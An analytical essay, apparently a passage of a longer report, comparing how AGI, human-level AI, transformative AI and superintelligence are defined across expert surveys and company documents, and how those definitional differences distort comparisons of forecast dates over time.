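The difference in definitions does not explain the whole 171-year gap. Brooks told Axios that machines in 2029 would be only about as smart as a mouse. A machine like that could not hold a convincing conversation for several hours, so Brooks also rejected Kurzweil's date for passing the Turing test. They also disagreed about the pace of progress. Kurzweil expected software to improve exponentially, whereas Brooks expected deep learning to reach its limits and thought that AGI would need hundreds more algorithms. Measuring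 how much of the gap comes from the definitions would require a date from Brooks for the Turing test, or one from Kurzweil for a robot with human dexterity.

In Hinton's interview, the event being forecast changed during the conversation. Hinton accepted Ford's definition of AGI as AI that can reason in a general way, like a human. But when Ford asked when a computer would be as intelligent as a person overall, Hinton doubted that anyone would build a single general-purpose machine of that kind. He expected communities of systems instead, an idea close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Hinton gave a range of 10 to 100 years only after Ford narrowed the question to a two-hour Turing test, so the range is not a forecast for AGI.

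LeCun would not have accepted the same test. He told Ford that it was too easy to trick and that, to some extent, it had "already been and gone". He thought that much of intelligence has nothing to do with language, and that orangutans, which have no language, are almost as smart as people. In his view, machines first had to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and other obstacles might remain after that.

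| Interviewee | What they discussed | When they expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine that passes a Turing test lasting several hours | 2029 |
| Hinton | One or more systems that pass a two-hour Turing test | 10 to 100 years |
| LeCun | AGI, after machines have learned common sense by observation | Perhaps 50 or 100 years |
| Stuart Russell | A general-purpose intelligence much like our own | Within the lifetime of Russell's children |
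| Brooks | Human dexterity, memory, long-term goals and awareness | 2200 |

These answers also come in different forms. Kurzweil and Brooks each gave a year by which they put the chance at 50%. Hinton gave a range that he said contained "a reasonable amount of probability". Russell, a computer scientist, thought it futile to predict when conceptual breakthroughs would happen.

Since 16 of the 18 guesses are anonymous, nobody can sort them by the definition each researcher had in mind. The cluster of early guesses may come from people who were thinking of a conversation test, or from people who had the same target as everyone else but expected faster progress. The 2099 average is reasonable evidence that prominent researchers in 2018 thought something they would call human-level AI was far away, but it is poor evidence about the timing of any particular ability.

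### Whether abilities would arrive together

A single date for human-level AI works well if the main abilities reach the human level at about the same time. If conversation, scientific research and manual skill all reach it between 2038 and 2042, "about 2040" is a good answer under almost any definition. If they reach it in 2030, 2045 and 2070 instead, people who mean different things by human-level AI can all be right while giving dates up to forty years apart.

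Some forecasters did expect AI to reach these abilities close together. Müller and Bostrom report a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference, who gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. On those dates, treating the Turing test and Nobel-level research as the same milestone would change a forecast by only five years.

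Bostrom told Ford that a difficult Turing test, with experts questioning the machine for an hour or so, is "AI-complete", meaning that only a general artificial intelligence could pass it. Kurzweil's view of language is similar. If they were right, one well-chosen test could show that a machine had all the other abilities, and it would not matter much whether a definition mentioned conversation, professions or goals.

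The exact threshold would also matter little if machines passed through the human level quickly. The NZ Herald article attributes this expectation to Bostrom and describes human-level intelligence as a "little-observed marker" on the way to superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom explain that a machine with roughly human ability could create a more intelligent one, which could do the same, and so on. Kurzweil likewise told Ford that machines would become superhuman as soon as they reached the human level. The survey respondents were less sure. They gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, so readers in 2014 had good reason to ask exactly where the human level was.

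Several experts said that machines would match people in some abilities sooner than in others. Hinton expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things, such as interpreting medical images, while remaining much worse at others, such as reasoning about those images. Russell expected machines to overtake people in one area after another, and told Ford that AGI would not be "a single finishing line that we cross". He expected early AGI systems to be "very spiky", with a range of abilities quite unlike a person's. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had similarly commented on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire that computers were already superhuman in many respects.

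Even Kurzweil expected machines to match people in some abilities before others. Computers had quickly gone from weak to superhuman play at Go, but he thought language would take longer because machines lacked knowledge of the real world. Russell had a further reason to expect that no machine would ever match people evenly across abilities. Once a machine can read, it can read every book ever written. The assumption that abilities would arrive together was therefore more a simplification that came from asking for one date than a prediction experts had settled on.

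The choice of definition matters more when AI improves faster in some areas than in others. Machines could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition while still failing at a large minority of professions. They would meet Tegmark's only after reaching human level in their weakest area, and by then they might be far better than people in most others and close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Machines could therefore meet these two definitions of "human-level" decades apart.

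Two comments on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, published by PT-AI, show how far apart answers to the same wording could be. An anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for one profession would count, and thought that, if so, machines might already have reached HLMI, depending on how one divided up the professions. J. Mark Bishop accepted that machines might match or even exceed people in some narrow professions, such as piloting military drones, but took the definition to require most professions at once and answered that this would "never" happen.

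## AGI and superintelligence in forecasts after 2020

Early definitions of AGI differed on whether it required human-level ability. Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems to rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 as the title for a book that defined it much less demandingly. The book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", plus the ability to solve a variety of problems and learn to solve new ones, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). A machine could meet this definition and still be worse than most people at most things.

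Most later definitions compare machines with people, but they differ in which people and which tasks they use. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions for Google DeepMind and guessed that 100 AI experts would define AGI in 100 related but different ways.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions", but it requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform people rather than match them. The charter also measures work by its value, so a highly paid profession counts for more than its share of the workforce.

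If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, the work it must be able to do can change as AI improves. For example, if AI makes translation almost free, translation stops being a large part of economically valuable work, and jobs that machines can't do make up a larger share.

The charter doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform, and readers have interpreted it very differently. Sarma and colleagues paraphrase the definition as performing most economically valuable work "at or above human level", and consider it similar to HLMI. Morris and colleagues think it best matches a level at which AI performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults.

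Readers also disagree about whether the charter's definition covers physical work, which it doesn't exclude. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better, which leaves out physical work and lets a machine qualify by matching humans. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a definition that doesn't mention work, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

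### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, proposed a target called transformative AI, defined as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition involves no comparison with people. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used it in an influential 2020 forecast based on estimates of the brain's computing power.

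According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often define the idea as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or as the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. If the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would mean growth of about 30%, and the economy would double in less than three years. Automating a substantial fraction of cognitive labour might produce much less growth than that, so the two definitions could be met at quite different dates.

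The definition of transformative AI is neither stricter nor looser than that of AGI, because either could exist without the other. A company could keep an AGI to itself, with no visible effect on the economy. Specialised systems for designing drugs, materials and power plants might together transform the economy even though none of them was general.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe Cotra's 2020 median, around 2050, as a date for "AGI arrival". If society takes years to change after a capable system exists, this description makes it seem that Cotra expected slower AI progress than she did.

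### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th. A system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. To qualify for a level, a system has to perform that well across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

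Above the lowest level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, has to match that of people who can read and write English. This makes the standard much higher for specialised work such as programming, because the median adult cannot write software.

Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks partly because robots lagged behind other kinds of AI. They think physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. They require only a demonstration that the system can do the tasks, not that anyone uses it, because laws or ethical objections might keep a capable system out of use.

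"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper, classified ChatGPT and several of its competitors as Emerging AGI, the lowest level on its scale, and no system as Competent AGI, the next level. Anyone who uses this scale to forecast when AGI will arrive has to specify a level, because systems had already reached the lowest one by 2023. The paper described Competent AGI as the best match for many earlier definitions.

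Google DeepMind's own researchers have since described that level more loosely. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, but describe it as roughly the median performance of today's humans on most cognitive tasks. They don't mention that the original definition compared AI with skilled adults. Read literally, their version is much easier to meet on tasks that require training.

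### Top experts as the standard

Other forecasters have raised the standard well above median human ability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work independently on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei also assumed that its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a single slow system with a Nobel laureate's ability would not be enough.

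In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced another expert-level target, "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which the AI Futures Project adopted for its forecasting model. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. With enough computing resources, such a system could automate almost all remote work.

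The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a more detailed definition for the 2026 round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 median. Under this definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system that a company uses only internally does not count.

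The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025. Without a fixed date, the standard could rise as people used AI to improve their work. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it.

Panel members forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which might be later than its actual arrival if the evidence was disputed. A footnote to the results describes the target as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the very best and omits the cost limit. A reader who sees only the footnote will think the panel was forecasting a more capable system.

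### A well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a lower standard, defining AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their method on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. The method divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and AGI requires the full 100%.

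| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

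The total rose by 30 points in two years, but GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly. Those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. A forecast that extends the total's past rate of increase would put the remaining points about three years away, which assumes that models will start to improve at these abilities.

Because each ability is capped, the score can also fail to reflect major advances. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solves famous open problems cannot score higher there.

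Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they do not treat the score as a measure of how much work AI could automate. A system could score 100% without knowing how to do an accountant's job, although it could presumably learn. A system without human-like memory might still do a great deal of paid work.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, though not the same ten, and object that earlier tests lacked robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system would get a profile, rather than a single score, showing what percentage of the sample it outperforms in each ability.

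They suggest that a system above the median in all ten abilities would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That understates how hard the standard is, because a typical person would not meet it. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the actual share would be larger, but still less than half.

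### What forecasters dropped and what they added

The older survey definitions of HLMI covered both physical and mental work. Müller and Bostrom compared machines with a typical human, and Grace and colleagues required machines to be cheaper than human workers.

| Target | Range of tasks | Human standard | Physical work | Cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not excluded | No condition | Capability |
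| Transformative AI (2016, 2020) | None specified | None | Counts if it contributes to the change | No condition | Impact |
| Competent AGI (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Excluded | No condition | Capability |
| Powerful AI (2024) | Most relevant fields | Better than a Nobel Prize winner | Only by controlling equipment through a computer | No condition | Capability |
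| TED-AI (2024–25) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Best human professionals | Excluded | No condition | Capability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Excluded | No condition | Capability |
| LEAP (2026) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | At most five times human cost | Commercial availability |

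None of the AGI definitions explicitly requires physical work, and only LEAP's limits cost. That limit is much looser than the older requirement that AI be cheaper than people. The human standard has often risen from a typical worker to an expert or the best people in a field, although Hendrycks et al. and Genewein et al. both compare AI with fairly ordinary adults.

Some definitions of AGI and superintelligence already left out physical work before 2020. Morris and colleagues trace this exclusion to Legg, who described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and Bostrom also defined superintelligence in cognitive terms. Part of the apparent drift in definitions therefore comes from comparing surveys about work with forecasts from a separate tradition that had always been mainly about cognitive ability.

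Leaving out physical work makes the date earlier if robots continue to lag, since physical work might have been the last obstacle, while requiring a top expert's performance makes the date later. None of these surveys varied the human standard while keeping everything else fixed, so the net effect on forecasters' dates is unknown.

LEAP's definition is nearly always easier to meet than the one Grace and colleagues used, which required machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than any human worker. Such machines would easily meet LEAP's conditions on tasks, human standard and cost, and could fail to meet its definition only if nobody sold them.

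LEAP's definition is neither stricter nor looser than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires much more skill but leaves out physical work.

Whether AGI already exists can also depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that existing generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported this claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone selected and scored the definitions, so other people might classify some of them differently.

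### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI also affected who could profit from OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested in the company in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

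The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. Willison points out that companies need something more concrete if a contract depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. OpenAI alone could decide when it had, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

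In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test for AGI. Under the reported test, systems would have to be able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. The passage Willison quotes mentions only this profit requirement, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older requirement about work.

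This test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn, so Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems could generate the full return Microsoft was allowed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of about that size, on investments of roughly $13 billion.

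Profit is a poor guide to general ability. A company could earn $100 billion from one popular product that did only a few things well. It could also build a system able to do nearly all human work and earn much less, if competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The new target was therefore stricter than the charter's definition if the contract required meeting both, but neither stricter nor looser if the profit test replaced that definition.

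Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement in October 2025. The new terms, as published by Microsoft (2025), do not define AGI, but they require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Once the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

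OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder reported. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead set a target of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but said they would define what that meant when the time came.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. OpenAI had been paying 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison took the wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president,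 Greg Brockman, later confirmed that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should therefore ask who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who benefits. A forecast of when OpenAI would declare AGI was partly a forecast about these incentives. Since April 2026 a declaration no longer ends the payments, so OpenAI can use the word more freely. A later announcement is weaker evidence that a system has met any particular standard than one an independent panel had to verify.

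### Superintelligence after 2020

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Later authors use the same word but change how far the machine must surpass people, on which tasks, or which people it is compared with.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses "superintelligence" for systems whose cognitive abilities "surpass human beings in virtually all domains". This definition covers the same range as Bostrom's but is looser because it omits "greatly". The paper adds, though not as a firm requirement, that such a system could potentially set its own goals, which Bostrom's definition doesn't mention.

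The top level in Morris and colleagues' scale is looser than Bostrom's definition in two respects. Any margin over humans is enough, and the system needs it only across a "wide range" of non-physical tasks rather than virtually all of them. The level could be stricter in one respect, since the system has to outperform every human, while Bostrom's "humans" might mean typical people.

Genewein and colleagues set a far higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they describe tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence has to do better than this group and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Any system that could do this would also greatly exceed individual people, so the definition is stricter than Bostrom's.

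They considered an even higher threshold, at which adding a large group of people to the system would no longer improve its results. They rejected it partly because it wrongly suggests that people would then be obsolete, when the system would still need them to decide which results were worthwhile.

Genewein and colleagues see intelligence as a continuum, so they did not try to set an exact threshold for superintelligence. They refer to a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler tasks. People and machines would have scores on the same scale, with no natural break where superintelligence begins. Nobody can compute the score of a perfect agent, so the measure helps to explain the idea but cannot be used to judge whether a forecast has come true.

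*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay since updated to discuss newer models, argues against building AGI and superintelligence. Its baseline for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. This definition is also stricter than Bostrom's, which allows a single system and requires no particular speed.

Even the essay's "full" AGI has to do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. That system could count as a superintelligence under the definition in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, if "human beings" in that definition means typical people. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, although it would fall between their own definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

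Companies also use "superintelligence" without defining it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies control "superintelligence" with one in which many people have "truly general AI". Altman defines neither term, and the contrast is about who has power, so both terms could refer to the same technology. Readers cannot tell whether Altman's use of "superintelligence" is stricter or looser than Bostrom's.

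These differences affect forecasts of how quickly superintelligence will follow AGI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents started from machines that matched a typical human in most professions. Someone who starts from TED-AI is counting from a later point, when machines have already progressed from that level to that of the best experts, and should expect a shorter wait for the same superintelligence. Using Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence should lengthen the wait, because the machine has to surpass organisations as well as individuals. Two people could therefore expect the same rate of progress but disagree about whether the gap will last months or decades.

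## How to separate a changed belief from a changed definition

Suppose that in 2014 someone gave 2045 as their median year for human-level AI, and in 2026 they give 2034 for AGI. Their date has moved 11 years earlier. Part of the shift may come from expecting faster AI progress, and part from forecasting a different event.

Let M(t, d) be the median year a forecaster gives at time t for definition d. The belief part of a shift in M is the change over time with the definition held fixed, and the definition part is the change between definitions at a fixed time.

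### Two routes between the same two dates

A full split needs four dates. In this invented example, the forecaster considered both definitions in both years:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| In 2014 | 2045 | 2060 |
| In 2026 | 2028 | 2034 |

The published comparison would run from 2045 in the top left to 2034 in the bottom right. One route between them goes through 2028, so that the belief changes first and the definition afterwards:

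M(2026, new) − M(2014, old) = [M(2026, old) − M(2014, old)] + [M(2026, new) − M(2026, old)] = −17 + 6 = −11

The other route goes through 2060, so that the definition changes first:

M(2026, new) − M(2014, old) = [M(2014, new) − M(2014, old)] + [M(2026, new) − M(2014, new)] = 15 − 26 = −11

Both sums are correct, so there is no single correct split between belief and definition. The change in belief is 17 years by the first route and 26 by the second. The nine-year difference arises because the forecaster also changed their mind about how long AI would take to get from meeting the old definition to meeting the new one. In 2014 they expected this to take 15 years, and by 2026 they expected it to take only six.

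Reporting both figures, with the definition held fixed for each, is more informative than averaging the two routes. The average would give a belief part of 21.5 years, but no pair of answers differs by that amount.

Researchers can usually separate a changed belief from a changed definition only by reusing the old definition, because they can ask people the old question today but can't ask people in 2014 about a definition written later.

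Most comparisons have only the two dates in opposite corners of the table. Those dates give the total change of −11 years, but not how much of it comes from the changed belief and how much from the changed definition. The belief part could be −11 with no effect from the definition, or −40 with the definition adding 29 years. It could even be +10, if the forecaster became more pessimistic about progress while switching to a much easier target.

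### What follows if one definition is stricter

Knowing how the definitions are related can narrow this down. If definition A is stricter than definition B, anything that meets A must also meet B, so A cannot arrive first. A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose answers obey the rules of probability, must therefore think B at least as likely as A to have arrived by any given year. Take the year by which they give A a 50% chance. They must give B a chance of at least 50% by that year, so their median for B is the same year or an earlier one:

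M(t, B) ≤ M(t, A)

The same reasoning works for the 10% and 90% years. It also works for groups, because if every member's date for B is no later than their date for A, the group's median for B is no later than its median for A.

Now suppose that the example's 2014 forecast of 2045 was for the looser definition, B, and its 2026 forecast of 2034 was for the stricter one, A. In 2026 the forecaster must put B at 2034 or earlier, so their date for B has moved at least 11 years earlier. In 2014 they must have put A at 2045 or later, so their date for A has also moved at least 11 years earlier. If the later forecast uses a stricter definition but gives an earlier date, the forecaster's belief must have changed, even though two of the four dates are missing. The actual shifts in the invented example were larger, at 17 and 26 years.

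If the definitions came in the opposite order, the same two dates would not prove that the forecaster's beliefs had changed. A forecaster who in 2014 expected A in 2045 might already have expected B by 2034.

| New definition | New date | What follows for a coherent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Earlier | The belief moved earlier by at least the difference |
| Stricter | Later | Nothing |
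| Looser | Earlier | Nothing |
| Looser | Later | The belief moved later by at least the difference |
| Neither stricter nor looser | Either | Nothing |

Many well-known pairs of targets belong in the last row. One is Müller and Bostrom's HLMI and the AGI in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The bound cannot be used to compare forecasts for these two targets.

### From the most cited authors to the 2023 survey

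The bound applies to Müller and Bostrom and the 2023 survey, because a machine that beats people at every task, and at lower cost, can also do most professions as well as a typical human. The most cited authors gave 2050 for the looser target in 2013, and respondents to the 2023 survey gave 2047 for the stricter one. If the two groups were comparable and their forecasts coherent, the date experts expected for the looser target moved at least three years earlier.

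The 2047 date comes from a different method of combining answers. Adamczewski's figure of 2043, the median of the years respondents named, is a closer match and raises the minimum to seven years. Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their averages, while Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years. Entering them that way in both surveys could only make the older date later, so this difference doesn't weaken the result.

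The size of the older sample matters, since only 29 of the most cited authors replied. With that many answers, the 95% interval for the median runs from about the ninth-earliest to the ninth-latest. Because people tend to answer in round decades, that interval could easily be wider than seven years.

Only the 50% year gives evidence that beliefs shifted toward earlier dates. The most cited authors gave 2024 for a 10% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance, and the matching 2023 medians were 2028 and 2073. The 2023 dates are slightly later but are for a stricter definition, so they don't show whether beliefs changed.

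Comparing the 2023 survey with all 170 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gives an even weaker result. Their combined median was 2040, so the 2023 survey has both a stricter definition and a later date, whichever of its medians one uses. If the same respondents would have said 2060 in 2013 for "every task, better and more cheaply", then the expected date under that definition has since moved earlier. If they would have said 2047, it has not changed, and if they would have said 2042, it has moved later. Nobody asked them, so even the direction of the change is unknown.

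### From the 2016 survey to the 2026 panel

The 2016 survey gave 2061 as the date for HLMI. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, which looks like a shift of 11 years earlier in a decade.

But LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Removing that assumption, as in the calculation at the start, gives a median of roughly 2057. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 90% instead, the same calculation gives about 2053. If it is 70%, the median is about 2063, which is later than the 2016 date.

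The calculation also assumes that the probability is spread evenly between the panel's 50% year, 2050, and its 75% year, 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 2039 as the 25% year, so the second quarter of the probability takes 11 years and the third takes 15. The probability thins out over time, so the true figure is probably a little earlier than halfway. More seriously, the experts who doubt that AGI will come before 2100 may also be the ones who expect it late in the century if it does come. Checking how much this matters would require the experts' individual answers.

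The two surveys also attach different conditions to their dates. The 2016 respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance to "not before 2100", and some of that may account for wars or other disruptions. Excluding those scenarios would make their date earlier than 2057.

Using 2057 as a working figure reduces the shift from 11 years to about four. The shift may even disappear, because Grace and colleagues also give 2057 as their respondents' prediction when they compare it with another survey.

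The definition became looser in the meantime, apart from LEAP's condition that the system be on sale. An earlier date under a looser definition doesn't show whether beliefs changed.

The change in definition only has to account for four years of the difference between the forecasts, and it could plausibly account for many more. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the target from 90% to 99% of paid tasks added 25 years. LEAP's definition requires 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, while the 2016 definition requires all tasks, including physical ones. If the 2016 researchers would have forecast AGI by 2045 under LEAP's definition, the LEAP panel is more pessimistic about the pace of progress than they were.

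Comparing the 2023 survey with LEAP gives an even stranger result. The 2023 survey used the strict 2016 definition and got 2047, while LEAP used a looser one and got 2050 or 2057, depending on which estimate is used. Taken literally, the bound implies that the date experts expected moved at least three years later, and perhaps ten, between October 2023 and spring 2026.

That is hard to believe, because experts who answered LEAP's questions in both 2025 and 2026 raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. The more likely explanation is that LEAP asked different people in a different way. Its panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, while the 2023 respondents had all published at AI venues.

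LEAP's question also asks panel members to forecast whether and when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which is different from forecasting AGI itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the online critic titotal, works through the effect of similar wording in an earlier LEAP question about the speed of progress by 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would mistakenly report it 20% of the time if progress were slower. Their probability that the panel will report rapid progress should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Reading that 36% as the expert's belief about progress would overstate it by more than half.

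In the AGI question, the panel could make the date later if it argued for years about borderline systems, or earlier if it was easily impressed. titotal suspects that many respondents to the earlier question overlooked the panel and answered only about progress. If the same happened with AGI, LEAP's 2050 date mixes forecasts for two slightly different events.

### Different people, different questions

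The strange result for LEAP illustrates a wider problem. M(t, d) describes one forecaster or one fixed group, but most surveys recruit new people each time, so a difference between groups looks exactly like a change of mind.

Such differences can be large even when the wording and the date are the same. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in the AGI conferences gave a median date ten years earlier than the most cited authors did. If a later survey had repeated the question without the AGI group, it would probably have reported a later date even if nobody had changed their mind. This may partly explain the results of *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

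Where respondents come from can also affect a survey's dates. In 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of a sample rose by 30 percentage points, the combined date would move about three years earlier (0.3 × 11 = 3.3). This is a rough estimate, because a sample's median isn't generally the weighted average of its subgroups' medians, but it equals the smaller of the two minimum shifts for the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom note that the USA was strongly represented among those authors. Their seniority is less of a concern, because neither seniority nor citations predicted respondents' dates in the 2016 survey.

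Question format can have a similar effect. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI twice as far away as those who named years. If a survey team used both formats one year and only one of them the next, the reported date would shift even if nobody's views had changed. For the same reason, the minimum shift for the most cited authors depends on using the half of the 2023 sample that was asked in the matching format. The other half gave 2057, and a later date under a stricter definition doesn't show whether beliefs changed.

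### Dates that recede as the years pass

A forecaster who always expects AI in 20 years will predict 2034 if asked in 2014 and 2046 if asked in 2026. The predicted date moves 12 years later, which can look like growing pessimism, but the expected wait is still 20 years.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this pattern in 95 predictions published since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the year by which the predictor gave AI a 50% chance, if there was one, and the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions classified as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the other 33. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death,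 so they rejected the idea.

The paper became known for a different claim, based on a mistaken comparison, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet column used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction. Some people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

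The predictions still clustered after the correction, but less evenly across groups. Armstrong regrouped them by type of predictor, and 36% of the total fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The clustering therefore seems weaker among other AI researchers, who answer most of the large surveys, than among AGI researchers and futurists. The data also mix several targets, because Armstrong did not adjust the dates for systems somewhat below or above human level. Changing definitions may also have affected the evidence for receding dates.

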